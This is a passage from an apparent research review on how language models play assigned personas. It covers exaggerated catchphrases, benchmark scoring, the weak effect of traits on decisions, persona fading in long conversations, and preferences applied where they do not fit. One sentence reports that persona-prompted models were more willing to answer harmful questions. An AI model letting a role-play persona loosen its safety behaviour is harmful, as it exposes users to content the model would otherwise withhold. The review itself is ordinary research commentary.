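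Some prompts explicitly instruct the model to display a character's traits. *RoleCraft-GLM* (2024) generated training data with a prompt that instructed the model to "accurately display your personality traits" when answering questions and to "fully mimic" the character's style. Taken literally, these instructions give the model no reason to leave a trait out of an answer.

*High-quality generation of dynamic game content via small language models* (2026) gives a little more guidance for its game characters. The knight John Kantakouzenos has a public catchphrase, "For honor and the Golden Chalice!", and a private one, "Hope is but a fleeting shadow." These labels roughly indicate where he should use each phrase, but not how often.

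The best evidence that mentioning a trait leads a model to display it comes from an experiment by Shin and colleagues, in which a single off-topic persona fact made the model use the persona more in replies where it was irrelevant. The experiment doesn't show why. The model may infer that the fact is important, or it may have learned from conversations in which people mention every fact they have been given.

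Dialogue researchers encountered the second problem years before chat models became popular. In PersonaChat, the 2018 dataset from which Shin and colleagues took their facts, pairs of crowdworkers each received a short profile and played that person while getting to know each other. They had only a few turns, so they packed in their facts. A model trained on these conversations learns that a reply usually contains something from the profile. In a 2020 paper on personalized dialogue, Zheng and colleagues called such data persona-dense and contrasted it with persona-sparse data from ordinary conversation, in which people seldom say anything about who they are.

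Training on persona-sparse data has the opposite risk, because the model may learn to ignore a profile that rarely affects the replies. To address this, Zheng and colleagues built a model that predicts from the context how much weight to give the persona in each reply. *Beyond Dialogue* (2025) matched profiles to training dialogues scenario by scenario and sentence by sentence, so that the traits in the profile agree with what the character does in that scene. Current chat models learn from far broader data than PersonaChat, so the habits in its dialogues may not explain theirs.

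A description can also specify when a trait applies. Mara's might read, "She says 'steady as she goes' when somebody is panicking." *Memory-Driven Role-Playing* tests a more elaborate version of this, although it criticizes bare trait lists for causing generic replies and drift, not exaggeration. Its method links each side of a character to the situations and phrases that should bring it out, and instructs the model to choose the relevant side before replying. Qwen3-8B's average score rose slightly, from 7.95 to 8.12 out of 10. Its score for choosing the right side of the character for the scene rose from 8.60 to 8.99 in Chinese but fell from 8.03 to 7.56 in English, so spelling out the situations evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will follow them.

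### Copying sample lines

Developers often add sample lines to a character's description because a voice is easier to show than to describe. OpenAI's 2025 prompting guide for GPT-4.1 warned that models may use these lines verbatim and start to sound repetitive, and advised developers to tell the model to vary them. This is practical advice from a company that sees many prompts, not an experimental result.

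In *RoleLLM*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2023) made GPT-4 play a character by giving it a description, catchphrases and the five exchanges from the character's script that best matched the user's question. They formatted these exchanges as if the model had already spoken them. They mention that replies had a less distinct style when the model got fewer examples. More examples thus seem to strengthen a voice, but this observation doesn't show whether the model is copying the character's words or has picked up the character's manner.

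Buakhaw and colleagues tried to reduce repeated catchphrases by banning overused lines, such as "Stay sharp" and "Better be careful out there", in one of their prompts for game characters. They also suggested dozens of more casual replacements, but one of these, "Better be careful", is just a shorter version of a banned line. They also recommended "Every warrior dreams of it", which appears word for word in the prompt's sample dialogue.

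They tested two prompts that differed only in this guidance on wording. On a set of practice dialogues, the guidance raised BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences a reply shares with a reference answer, from 0.030 to 0.050. The model may well have picked up the recommended phrases, which would bring its replies closer to practice answers written in the same style. On the hidden test, the contest's dialogue score was 0.612 with or without the guidance.

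### How earlier uses encourage later ones

Before each reply, a chat model processes the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If it has used a catchphrase three times, its input contains those three uses as well as any in the system prompt. In *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), Xu and colleagues repeated a sentence in a language model's input and measured how likely the model was to produce it again. The probability rose with each repetition, and it usually rose most for sentences that were likely to begin with, as a catchphrase from the system prompt would be. But their models were continuing ordinary text, not playing characters.

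Even weak feedback of this kind could matter in a long conversation. Suppose that Mara has a 20% chance of saying "steady as she goes" in her first reply, and that each use adds 10 percentage points to the chance in later replies. If *p* is the expected chance in one reply, the expected chance in the next is

*p* + 0.1 × *p* = 1.1*p*

After ten replies, Mara's chance of using the phrase would have grown to about 0.2 × 1.1¹⁰, or 52%. Without feedback, it would still be 20%. Feedback would also make conversations less alike. In about one in nine, Mara wouldn't use the phrase in her first ten replies, so her chance would stay at 20%. In others, a few early uses would soon make it a habit.

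Characters in the *PersonaArena* transcripts repeat gestures and phrases. When Qwen3-32B plays Henry Long, a supermarket owner waiting for new tyres, he takes a small leather-bound notebook from his inside pocket in three successive rounds, and does it twice in two of them. The prompts had explicitly told the model not to repeat past behaviour. Caleb Black, a bank clerk choosing between two phones, mentions "the envelope's precise placement" in six consecutive rounds when played by the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. The same model, playing a housewife named Emma Butler, asks both her former love interest and her mother, "Do you think I'm being too quiet about my past?"

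GPT-5.1 repeated concerns rather than sentences. Its Caleb is supposed to care about value for money as well as other people's opinions, but he keeps returning to how a phone will look at work. Its Henry decides on his tyres quickly, then repeatedly asks when the car will be ready. These examples are closer to what happened to Ned Flanders than the notebook is, because one trait has crowded out the others while the dialogue remains fluent. Both characters are ordinary men with mild dilemmas, and *PersonaArena* reports that models had more trouble with such characters than with dramatic ones.

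The transcripts can't establish that earlier mentions of the notebook caused later ones. Henry's description and the waiting room are part of the situation in every round, so they could prompt the model to mention the notebook each time, even if its earlier mentions had no effect. A researcher could test this by continuing the same conversation twice, once with the full history and once with the earlier mentions removed. If the notebook appeared less often in the second version, the earlier mentions were contributing to the repetition. Assigned personas also often fade in long conversations, which would work against any such effect.

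### The Deflanderization entry

The obvious remedy for a model that overacts is to tell it not to, as Buakhaw and colleagues did in the 2025 Commonsense Persona-Grounded Dialogue Challenge. In this contest, run by Sony AI, models play merchants and guild receptionists in a fantasy game. One task tested whether the model called the right game functions, such as one to look up a weapon. Another tested whether its dialogue suited the character, and a third combined the two. In the prompting track, every team had to use GPT-4o-mini.

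The team first compared replies from the organizers' starter prompt with the reference answers. The starter prompt often led to elaborate role-play about the fantasy setting, while the reference answers dealt with what the player wanted. In their new prompt, the team told the model, "Play this character without over-acting," and asked for short, simple speech "like a real person in that world". They also told it to use only the knowledge provided and allowed it to say it was unsure.

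On the public leaderboard, the team's best entry came second for function calls, fifth for dialogue and second for the combined task. In the final results, it came third for both function calls and dialogue and remained second for the combined task. The final evaluation of dialogue included human judges, and the team ranked first for its responses but seventh for its use of knowledge. A prompt that asks for brief answers and permits uncertainty might produce this difference, but nobody tested that.

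The rankings reveal little about the instruction against overacting because the best entry also left out the description of the game world and added two turns of sample dialogue. The scores on the hidden test for the combined task are more informative:

| Prompt | Function calls | Dialogue | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizers' starter prompt | 0.422 | 0.598 | 0.510 |
| Deflanderization prompt alone | 0.436 | 0.614 | 0.525 |
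| Team's best entry | 0.587 | 0.615 | 0.601 |

The best entry leads almost entirely because of its function calls. Its dialogue score is only 0.001 higher than that of the deflanderization prompt alone, so toning down the role-play contributed little to the team's high placing in the combined task.

Only the comparison between the first two rows isolates the deflanderization prompt, and the difference is small. Another team's results give some idea of how much such scores vary by chance. *Talk Less, Call Right* (Ruangtanusak, Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul, 2025) reports 0.442 for function calls and 0.597 for dialogue with what appears to be the same starter prompt. The two teams' function scores differ by 0.020, more than the 0.014 that the deflanderization prompt added. Their dialogue scores are nearly the same, which makes the 0.016 gain in dialogue more credible.

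Even if that gain is real, the wording about overacting may not have caused it. The prompt also included instructions to be brief and not to guess, and either could have brought the replies closer to short reference answers. Ruangtanusak and colleagues raised their dialogue score to 0.617 with a prompt they had revised to prevent errors in function calling. A cleaner test would add the sentence about overacting to an otherwise identical prompt, then compare the number of theatrical phrases as well as the overall scores. It would also need to follow the characters through long conversations, because flanderization is gradual and the contest scores don't measure whether a character becomes simpler over time.

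Ruangtanusak and colleagues found a more practical problem with role-play. They examined 13 turns. The model missed a function call in six, and in five it clearly spoke in character before making a call that should have come first. When a player asked to join a quest, for instance, the character replied "Great! You are accepted." without checking the quest. The team added rules about order instead of tone, requiring the model to call the function before writing any dialogue and normally limiting it to one call per turn. With these rules, the score for function calls rose from 0.442 to 0.531 and the dialogue score from 0.597 to 0.611. For a game developer, controlling when a character speaks may be more useful than asking it to speak less dramatically.

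### How benchmarks score style

Developers usually use benchmarks to test how well a model plays characters, and some benchmarks reward visible markers by design. *RoleLLM*, one of the earliest, defines good imitation of a speaking style partly as using the character's catchphrases and idioms, and gives the example of a pirate who says "matey" and "ahoy". Mara's "Ahoy, sailor!" reply would do well by that standard. In one sample from the benchmark, Hannibal Lecter is asked to count the items in a list of three fruits. He answers "Three, my dear" and calls them a charming little selection.

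*RoleLLM*'s scoring adds to this preference. It measures style with Rouge-L, which is based on the longest series of words that a reply and a reference answer share in the same order. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers from prompts that contained the character's catchphrases, so a model can gain points by reproducing GPT-4's mannerisms, and no part of the score specifically rewards restraint. Reviewers checked 200 samples, half with general instructions and half with questions about the character. They found that all the samples addressed the instruction, 84% also reflected the character's style, and 77% also did so correctly and elegantly. They assessed each sample separately, so they were not looking for mannerisms that recur across hundreds of answers.

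Comparing replies with reference answers can also discourage overacting. The 2025 challenge used similar measures of overlap, but its reference answers were plain and direct, so an elaborate reply was likely to lose points. Whether such a measure favors theatrical replies depends on how theatrical the reference answers are.

Measuring how distinctive a character sounds would create a similar problem. *From stage to page* (2023) applied two such measures to plays and found that the most distinctive characters often speak in dialect. In Shakespeare, the top character on both is Captain Fluellen in *Henry V*, a Welshman who says "prave pattle" for "brave battle". Shakespeare repeats the accent deliberately for comedy. A model trained to score highly on these measures could give any character a similar repeated marker, whether or not the scene was comic.

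Newer benchmarks use LLM judges to score several qualities separately. PersonaGym scores linguistic habits, CoSER scores fidelity to the character, and PersonaArena scores eight qualities, including emotional expression, personality traits and richness of interaction. None of the three scores overacting separately, though a judge can still consider it under another heading. The commentary on GPT-5.1's Henry, who lines up his keys and taps on papers, criticizes the gestures as "overly performative". GPT-5.1 still had the highest average of the models tested, 3.963 out of 5.

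*PersonaArena* also checks after each round whether the character has revealed something about its background, personality, values, interests and experiences. It normally ends the scene once most or all of these areas are covered, which treats a persona as a list of things to show. When the researchers let scenes run longer, the four models they tested scored 0.05 to 0.12 higher. Longer scenes give a character more chances to repeat itself, so either the repetition did not get worse or the judges gave more weight to other things.

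*Speech-DRAME* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2025) evaluates spoken role-play in two ways. Its archetype evaluation measures whether a voice suits a familiar role, for example whether a firefighter sounds calm and authoritative. Its realism evaluation starts from recordings of people and covers qualities including emotional expression, consistency of character and relevance to the context. A stereotyped performance could score well on the archetype evaluation but still seem unlike a real person.

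The benchmark also includes performances with a deliberately wrong role, scene or delivery. These can expose a judge that gives high marks to any vivid performance, which is a step towards penalizing overacting. They don't cover deliveries that suit the scene but are far too strong.

Shi and colleagues trained an automatic judge on these human ratings. On the benchmark's mostly synthetic speech, its scores correlated with people's at 0.629 for archetypes and 0.602 for realism. On recordings of human acting, the average correlation was −0.142. When the researchers compared performances by the same speaker, to exclude the effect of differences between voices, the judge's correlation was 0.029, while individual human raters agreed at 0.34. Its scores barely distinguished a person's better acting from their worse, so a developer who relied on such a judge to detect overacting could easily miss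 it.

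## Whether assigned traits shape choices, fit the situation and last

A model can speak unmistakably in character and still make the decisions the default Assistant would make. It can also play the character the same way in every situation, or gradually lose it as the conversation goes on. If assigned personas are often weak in these respects, overexpression describes only part of how models express an assigned identity.

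### Self-descriptions and behaviour

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 chat models personality questionnaires and then tasks that psychologists use to observe behaviour. One task measured sycophancy, the tendency to give in to other people's opinions. Each model judged moral dilemmas, then judged them again with a user's opposite opinion placed before each one, and was scored on how often it switched. In another task, a card game, the player chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earn points and bad cards lose them. Turning over more cards counted as taking more risk.

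When the models had no assigned personality, their questionnaire scores predicted their behaviour poorly. Only about 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the same direction as in people, compared with 50% expected by chance.

The researchers then told the models to be agreeable, or to be good at self-regulation, which means controlling impulses and pursuing goals. In people, agreeableness is associated with sycophancy, and self-regulation with taking fewer risks. To see where the personas had an effect, the researchers used logistic regression to infer from a model's scores whether it was playing the persona. Raising a score by one standard deviation multiplies the odds that the persona is present by *e* to the power of the coefficient. The ranges cover three wordings of the prompt.

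| Persona | Score | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | Self-reported agreeableness | 3.6 to 4.4 | 37 to 81 |
| Agreeable | Sycophancy | −0.05 to 0.32 | 0.95 to 1.4 |
| Self-regulated | Self-reported self-regulation | 2.2 to 2.9 | 9 to 18 |
| Self-regulated | Risk-taking | −0.14 to 0.20 | 0.87 to 1.2 |

The personas clearly changed the questionnaire answers but were almost undetectable in the tasks. The coefficients are not strictly comparable, because the questionnaire regressions used six traits at once and the task regressions used a single score, but this is unlikely to explain so large a gap. On the questionnaires, the self-regulation persona raised conscientiousness scores even more than self-regulation scores, and it lowered openness and agreeableness.

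Broad traits predict specific actions poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20, so the questionnaires may have been part of the problem. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, an overlapping team (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore asked 11 models about the exact behaviour under test, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in this game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the answers correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, about as well as people's intentions predict their actions. Scores on the Big Five, the broad traits that most personality questionnaires measure, correlated with behaviour on these tasks at 0.07 at most.

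In separate conversations, the correlation for sycophancy fell from 0.47 to −0.07, apparently because the model's own answers were no longer in its context. When Kocielnik and colleagues gave the models 30 different character descriptions, self-reports usually became more consistent from one conversation to the next. But the descriptions didn't make self-reports predict behaviour in any model where they had previously failed to.

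Assigned traits affect some choices. Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, had a model play a buyer demanding a refund. Agreeable buyers eventually gave up more than 40% of the money, while disagreeable ones gave up less than 10% for most of the negotiation. In a second task, two agents had to agree on which artworks to rescue from a museum fire. Extraverted agents reached agreement in 80% of cases and introverted ones in 40%. All the agreement rates are multiples of ten, which suggests each comes from only a few dialogues.

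The wording of the prompts may explain why these traits had an effect and those in *The Personality Illusion* had so little. The agreeable buyer's description included the word "cooperative", which comes close to an instruction to compromise. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) mentions earlier research in which a persona affected behaviour across different versions of a task only when words in its description corresponded to actions. Suchecki and Florès's over-determination study similarly found that an attribute influenced opinions most when its meaning was close to the question's.

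Changing trait-related features inside a model can also change its behaviour without a persona prompt. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, strengthened and weakened such features in a small model, which shifted both its advice on everyday situations and its performance on social tasks. This doesn't show that a persona prompt activates the same features.

### Decisions in stories

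Questionnaires and card games are not much like role-play, where a character has goals, relationships and a past. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested decisions inside stories. They took 20 recent magazine stories and 20 unpublished Chinese drama scripts, stopped each 50% to 70% of the way through, and let models play the characters from there without a fixed plot. The six models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

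At each of 3,846 decisions, the researchers ran the model again with the character's name, location and factual memories but without the rest of the persona. An LLM judge rated the actions chosen with and without the full persona on a five-step scale of how hard the character pushes: yield, hold, press, oppose, or cross a line, for example by force, theft or deception. The judge also read the character's description and the situation without seeing the action, then chose the step that fit the persona, sometimes also accepting a neighbouring step.

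Suppose Mara's employer asks her to sign a false safety report, and her description calls for opposing him. If the model opposes him with and without the persona, Mara is in character, but the persona wasn't needed to produce that choice. If the model opposes him only with the persona, the persona has changed the decision. If it doesn't oppose him in either case, the model's default behavior has overridden the persona.

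The main results cover the 2,824 decisions by characters whose answers in interviews during the story still matched their descriptions. Depending on the model, characters acted within the range their persona allowed in 80% to 86% of decisions. But in about three quarters of decisions, the model's default action was already within that range. The persona moved the action from outside that range to inside it in 16% to 18% of decisions for five models, and in only 7% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

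One character, Isolde Varne, puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint. She affirmed this in every interview and always scored 100 for traits. But at one point where her persona called for force, she backed down and made a more cautious choice, as the model did without the persona. Across all characters, the interview score for traits barely correlated with how often the persona changed decisions (−0.22 to 0.09, depending on the model). However, average interview scores were all between 87 and 96 out of 100, a narrow range that leaves little room for a correlation.

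Without the persona, the model did less than the persona called for in about one in six decisions and more in about one in ten. Zhang, Xu and colleagues conclude that the model acts with more restraint than the character would, which limits how far a character will go. The next table pools results from the six models.

| Persona calls for | Default does it | Character does it | Character does less | Character does more | Share of decisions |
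|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross a line | 66% | 80% | 20% | 0% | 17.5% |
| Oppose | 70% | 85% | 8% | 7% | 18.3% |
| Press | 80% | 86% | 3% | 11% | 52.9% |
| Hold | 66% | 69% | 3% | 28% | 6.8% |
| Yield | 59% | 67% | 0% | 33% | 4.5% |

The persona made the most difference where it called for opposing someone or crossing a line, raising the share of matching actions by about 15 percentage points. Crossing a line is the top of the scale, so a character can miss that call only by doing less. For the other rows, the share of actions that went beyond the call is what remains after subtracting those that matched it or fell short. Over the whole table, characters did less than the persona called for in about 7% of decisions and more in about 10%. The shortfall was concentrated in calls to cross a line, while characters who missed a call to hold or press usually did more than it called for.

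The endings are better evidence of general caution. Thirty-nine of the 40 original stories resolved their central conflict, but only seven of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved. In one original script, a secretary accepts a deal that would save her cousin, but in all six models' replays she neither accepts nor refuses it. When GPT-5.5 played whole stories without personas, the conflicts were even further from resolution, so the personas helped move the plots forward. But the same additional model managed the consequences of actions and the minor characters in every replay, and it may have contributed to the lack of resolution.

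The comparison at each decision may also underestimate the persona's effect. The model without the persona was still given the story so far, including what the character had done under the persona, and may have continued in the same way. The scale also measures only how forcefully a character acts, so a threat and a theft would count as the same decision.

### Variation between situations

A persona can strongly affect a model's choices and still be wrong if it affects all of them equally. In Whole Trait Theory, developed by the psychologists Fleeson and Jayawickreme, a trait is a distribution of momentary behaviour around a stable average, and goals and circumstances explain much of the variation. Suppose Mara's bluntness averages 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. It might be 3 with a grieving customer and 7 with a sailor about to let go of a rope. A model that plays her at 5 in every conversation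 matches her average but misses this variation.

A gentler captain would also shout at the sailor. *Towards Human-Like Interaction* (2026) notes more generally that social norms and the constraints of a task can lead people with different traits to the same choice. Some of the decisions that the persona left unchanged in *ANIMASK* are therefore not failures, because a believable character doesn't have to differ from the default in every decision.

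According to *Personas Are Not People* (2026), most of the variation in people's trait-related behaviour occurs within the same person from one moment to the next. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) estimated this within-person share at 72% to 74%. They used scores on 26 traits, values and attitudes from 5,001 Reddit posts, three from each of 1,667 users in different forums. The estimate includes measurement error, which may be large because two methods of scoring the same posts correlated at only 0.06 on average for individual traits.

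Harry and colleagues also found that three models, which they called "state-blind", gave nearly the same answers to users with very different psychological profiles. The profiles described the users, not the models' personas, so the result is only indirect evidence about role-play.

Two other studies varied the situation around an assigned personality. Han, Kwon and Gratch used identical trait prompts in small talk, the refund dispute, the museum fire and a conversation with someone in distress. An LLM judge detected the clearest differences between high and low levels of a trait in small talk and the museum fire, and weaker ones in the dispute and the supportive conversation. The researchers interpret this as human-like adaptation to context.

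Their word counts, however, show almost no adaptation to the setting. Agreeable agents scored between 10.3 and 10.4 for positive emotion words in all four settings, including the angry dispute over a refund, and disagreeable agents scored between 4.6 and 4.7. The judge had access to the setting, which the word count doesn't use, so the apparent adaptation may partly reflect expectations about each setting. An agreeable person would probably use fewer cheerful words in a dispute than in small talk, so the agreeable agents' failure to do so fits the definition of overexpression.

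Whether a model adjusts an assigned trait to fit the situation also depends on the trait. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 play a chat partner, a shop customer or an electronics salesperson, with one of five assigned traits or none. As a salesperson, it gave much the same overall impression with every trait except neuroticism. In an analysis of trait and role, the assigned trait accounted for 93% of the variance in how neurotic the model seemed. Role accounted for 42% of the variance in how open it seemed, and trait for 25%. A salesperson prompted to be anxious may therefore sound anxious with every customer, while one prompted to be curious may sound much like any other salesperson.

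*PTCBENCH* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared shifts in models' questionnaire scores with published human data. When models had no assigned personality, being in a bar, at home or at work changed their scores far less than people's. Imagined life events changed some models' scores more than people's. Divorce produced an average shift of 6.27 in Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.46 in GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.05 in people. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.07, close to the human figure, but this is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the model's conscientiousness and agreeableness each fell by more than 12 points. The exact ratios between model and human shifts are therefore doubtful, but the results suggest that a model can underreact to one kind of context and overreact to another.

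### Long conversations

Most tests of personas are short, but Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the villain Gaston and the computer HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds. In persona-directed dialogues, the user interviewed the character about itself. In goal-oriented dialogues, the user wanted practical help, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon. They cut the dialogues at ten points and asked the same test questions at each one, to measure how the preceding conversation affected the answers.

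The models became less faithful to their characters' knowledge and style and stayed in role less consistently, and the decline was steeper in goal-oriented dialogues. Their answers to a personality questionnaire moved away from the character's profile and towards those of the same model without a persona. The type of dialogue made a significant difference on every measure except instructions written for the particular character. The decline was smaller in larger models, but still significant in the largest.

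Luz de Araujo and colleagues also searched for word patterns that distinguished a persona's answers from the default, such as "Magnificent" for Gaston. They found 41% fewer patterns after a full dialogue. The original patterns had become rarer, and typical Assistant phrases more common. If earlier catchphrases encourage later ones, other influences evidently outweighed that effect on average. The totals can't show whether a single catchphrase sometimes survived as the others disappeared, which would be flanderization in the original sense.

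The return to default behaviour had some benefits. Models with a persona were initially worse at following general instructions and more willing to answer harmful questions, and both differences shrank as the persona faded. But a tutor meant to teach by asking questions gives the answers away when it reverts to the default. Few users will see the full effect, since the dialogues were longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations.

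The decline can start much earlier. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues in which Llama 2 drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), Li and colleagues proposed that the system prompt loses influence as the conversation grows. This would explain why personas fade in general, but not why practical requests speed up the fading. Such requests may give the model fewer chances to express the persona, and they resemble the conversations in which it learned to be the Assistant.

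The default persona can fade too, and studies of models' internal activations also show this. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that some of the 23 models it tested lost their usual Assistant manner in long coding sessions, and that a single reminder largely restored it. A similar reminder might restore an assigned persona, but it could also bring back the exaggeration.

*Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared how personas described themselves with how they came across in conversation. Seven models played people with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms, or had no persona, and talked about their working day for 18 turns. The models filled in a symptom scale from 0 to 36, and three LLM judges rated the conversation on the same scale without knowing the persona. On a sample of 20 texts, the judges' average ratings agreed closely with those of five psychologists.

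| Persona | Self-report, turn 6 | Self-report, turn 18 | Observers, turn 6 | Observers, turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 28.2 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| Moderate | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 10.8 |
| Low | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| None | 14.9 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

Self-reports hardly changed, while the visible symptoms of the high and moderate personas declined. The two personas differed by more than 11 points in self-reports but only about 4 in observers' ratings. The stable self-reports are unsurprising, because the model still had its description in the prompt when it filled in the scale. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues suggest that visible symptoms may have declined because the topic moved on, the neutral partner gave the model little to react to, or judges rate longer texts differently.

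Moderate personas were also harder to reproduce. In a separate experiment with single replies, self-reports had a standard deviation of 4.0 for moderate personas, 2.6 for high ones and 1.5 for low ones. Part of the difference comes from the scale, since scores near zero can't vary much, but this hardly applies to the high personas, which averaged 29 out of 36. Extreme descriptions may also give a model clearer guidance. A developer who asks for a slightly absent-minded character may get less consistent results than one who asks for a very scattered one.

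### Overdone and underdone at once

A model can overexpress a persona even when the persona has only weak effects on its decisions. Personas seem to be strongest in output that resembles their descriptions, such as self-reports, stated opinions and tone of voice, and weaker where the model has to work out what a trait implies for an action. They can also fade over a conversation, so that a character overdone in the first reply is hard to recognize by the hundredth.

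Models don't always overdo style either. *Back in Style* (2026) tested simulated users whose personas included habits such as writing in capitals or using chat acronyms. When given only a general character type, OpenAI's models left out the acronyms, and some models used capitals in the opposite way to what the persona required. Precise definitions of each habit largely corrected this. Models did worst on habits missing from the default Assistant's voice, so a model may exaggerate a familiar character such as a pirate and still fail to write like a hurried teenager.

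None of these studies shows that the same model expresses a persona too strongly in its style and too weakly in its decisions. *The Personality Illusion* measures self-reports and behaviour in the same models, but not style. *ANIMASK* scores interviews and decisions for the same characters, but it deducts interview points for contradicting the persona, not for overplaying it. Han, Kwon and Gratch come closest because they measure word choice and concessions in the same dialogues, but they have no standard for how cheerful or generous an agreeable buyer should be.

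A direct test would give one model a persona such as Mara and ask it the same questions early and late in a long conversation. Some questions would require only information, so judges could count unnecessary sea terms in the answers. Others would require a choice that a blunt captain and the default Assistant would make differently, such as whether to tell a user that his business plan will fail. Actors or writers given the same description could answer the same questions, to show how strongly Mara's traits should appear in each answer.

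## Instructions and personal facts applied where they do not belong

A model can follow an instruction correctly but apply it to a request that the instruction doesn't cover. To measure this error, researchers need to test the model on both requests that the instruction covers and requests that it doesn't.

*RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) divides requests into three groups. One of the paper's instructions tells the model to answer specific Python coding questions with code alone. A request to write a basic queue class in Python is in scope. A question about when the Haitian revolution began is out of scope, because it has nothing to do with the instruction. A question about good C++ libraries for trees is near-scope, because it resembles the requests the instruction covers but isn't one of them. For Mara, the earlier question about shipping costs in an online shop is near-scope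 in the same way.

### Asking a model to judge relevance

Stephan and colleagues collected 100 pieces of feedback, writing half themselves and generating the rest with GPT-4. Each piece applied only in some situations. For example, one asked for heart or kiss emojis in texts to a girlfriend called Maddie. They put the feedback in the prompt of Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, and told the model to apply it only where relevant. In a second version, the model first had to explain in two or three sentences whether the feedback applied.

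They then compared each reply with the model's reply without the feedback. On in-scope requests, the adherence score runs from −1 to 1 and is high if the new reply follows the feedback much better than the old one. On all other requests, the score is the average size of the change in either direction, ideally 0. They used simple rules to score 14 pieces of feedback, such as those about length, and GPT-4 to score the rest. The overall score is the average of adherence and one minus the unwanted change.

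| Method | Adherence in scope | Unwanted change elsewhere | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.59 |
| Feedback in the prompt, reasoning first | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.58 |
| Fine-tuning on in-scope answers | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.60 |
| The same, plus examples of where not to change | 0.367 | 0.133 | 0.62 |
| Preference training on in-scope answers | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.40 |
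| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.71 |

With the feedback in its prompt, the model changed replies where the feedback didn't apply almost three quarters as much as replies where it did. This comparison is rough, because ordinary variation between two replies also counts as unwanted change. When the model reasoned before replying, unwanted change halved, but adherence also fell by about 40%, so the overall score stayed the same. Reasoning made the model less likely to use the feedback in any reply, and only slightly better at identifying where it applied.

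### Training on where not to change

C3PO, the method that Stephan and colleagues propose, teaches the model the limits of a piece of feedback through examples. GPT-4 first lists categories slightly broader than the feedback's topic and writes in-scope and near-scope requests for each. Out-of-scope requests come from an existing public collection. Mistral-7B answers all of them without the feedback, then revises its in-scope answers to follow it. This produces three datasets:

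- in-scope requests, each with a revised answer marked as better and the original marked as worse
- near-scope requests with the original answers
- out-of-scope requests with the original answers

The training loss, which the model learns to minimize, has one term for each:

*L* = *L*_DPO(in-scope) + λ₁ *L*_SFT(out-of-scope) + λ₂ *L*_SFT(near-scope)

DPO, or direct preference optimization, trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. For a request *x* with revised answer *y*⁺ and original answer *y*⁻, its loss is

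−log σ( log [π(*y*⁺|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁺|*x*)] − log [π(*y*⁻|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁻|*x*)] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, π₀ is the probability before training, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the revised answer gains probability relative to the original. Stephan and colleagues show that, under some settings, this can push a model beyond the revised answers. SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, penalizes the model for giving its own original answers a low probability. The first term therefore teaches the new behaviour, while the other two preserve the old behaviour with strengths set by λ₁ and λ₂.

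Compared with prompting, C3PO reduced unwanted changes by 70% and adherence to the feedback by only 17%. Without the last two terms, preference training changed irrelevant replies as much as prompting did, so a model trained only on examples where the feedback applies doesn't learn to leave other replies unchanged. Those terms can also be too strict. Training the model to match its original probabilities for every word on out-of-scope requests made it follow the feedback much less where it applied.

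A character usually has several traits, so it matters whether each trait still applies only where it should when a developer combines them. Stephan and colleagues used C3PO to train small sets of additional weights for separate pieces of feedback, then added them together in pairs. Across ten pairs, adherence to the feedback barely fell and unwanted change stayed the same. They didn't test whole personas, and C3PO requires a new round of training for every piece of feedback, which is far more work than writing a sentence in a system prompt.

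### Preferences that a chatbot has stored

Many chatbots now store facts and preferences from earlier conversations and insert them into later prompts. Google warns users in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* that its assistant may show "over-personalization" by connecting unrelated topics.

Facts about the user differ from an identity given to the model. "The user is vegetarian" is evidence about what someone may want, and a model can respect it in a recipe without mentioning it. "You are Mara" assigns a character who is supposed to speak in every reply. Research on stored facts can show whether models hold back irrelevant text in their prompts, but not how often an assigned trait would surface in the same conversations. The harms differ too, since an unwanted reference to a user's illness is worse than an unwanted sea metaphor. Shin and colleagues provide more direct evidence about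 identities, since they gave models off-topic persona facts.

*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gave each of ten invented users five stored preferences, which were a role for the model (such as a comedian), a style, a tone, a habit (such as using emojis) and a nickname. Ten models wrote 39 kinds of formal message for these users, such as messages to a tax agent or a loan officer. Annotators had decided which preferences suited each message. For example, bold type is acceptable in a letter about a tax discrepancy, but humour isn't. In one failure, a message to a tenant screening company compared the user's rental history to a salad bar at a donut convention.

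Yoon and colleagues measured how often models applied preferences that suited the message and how often they applied ones that didn't. They also tested four models with a prompt to apply only suitable preferences.

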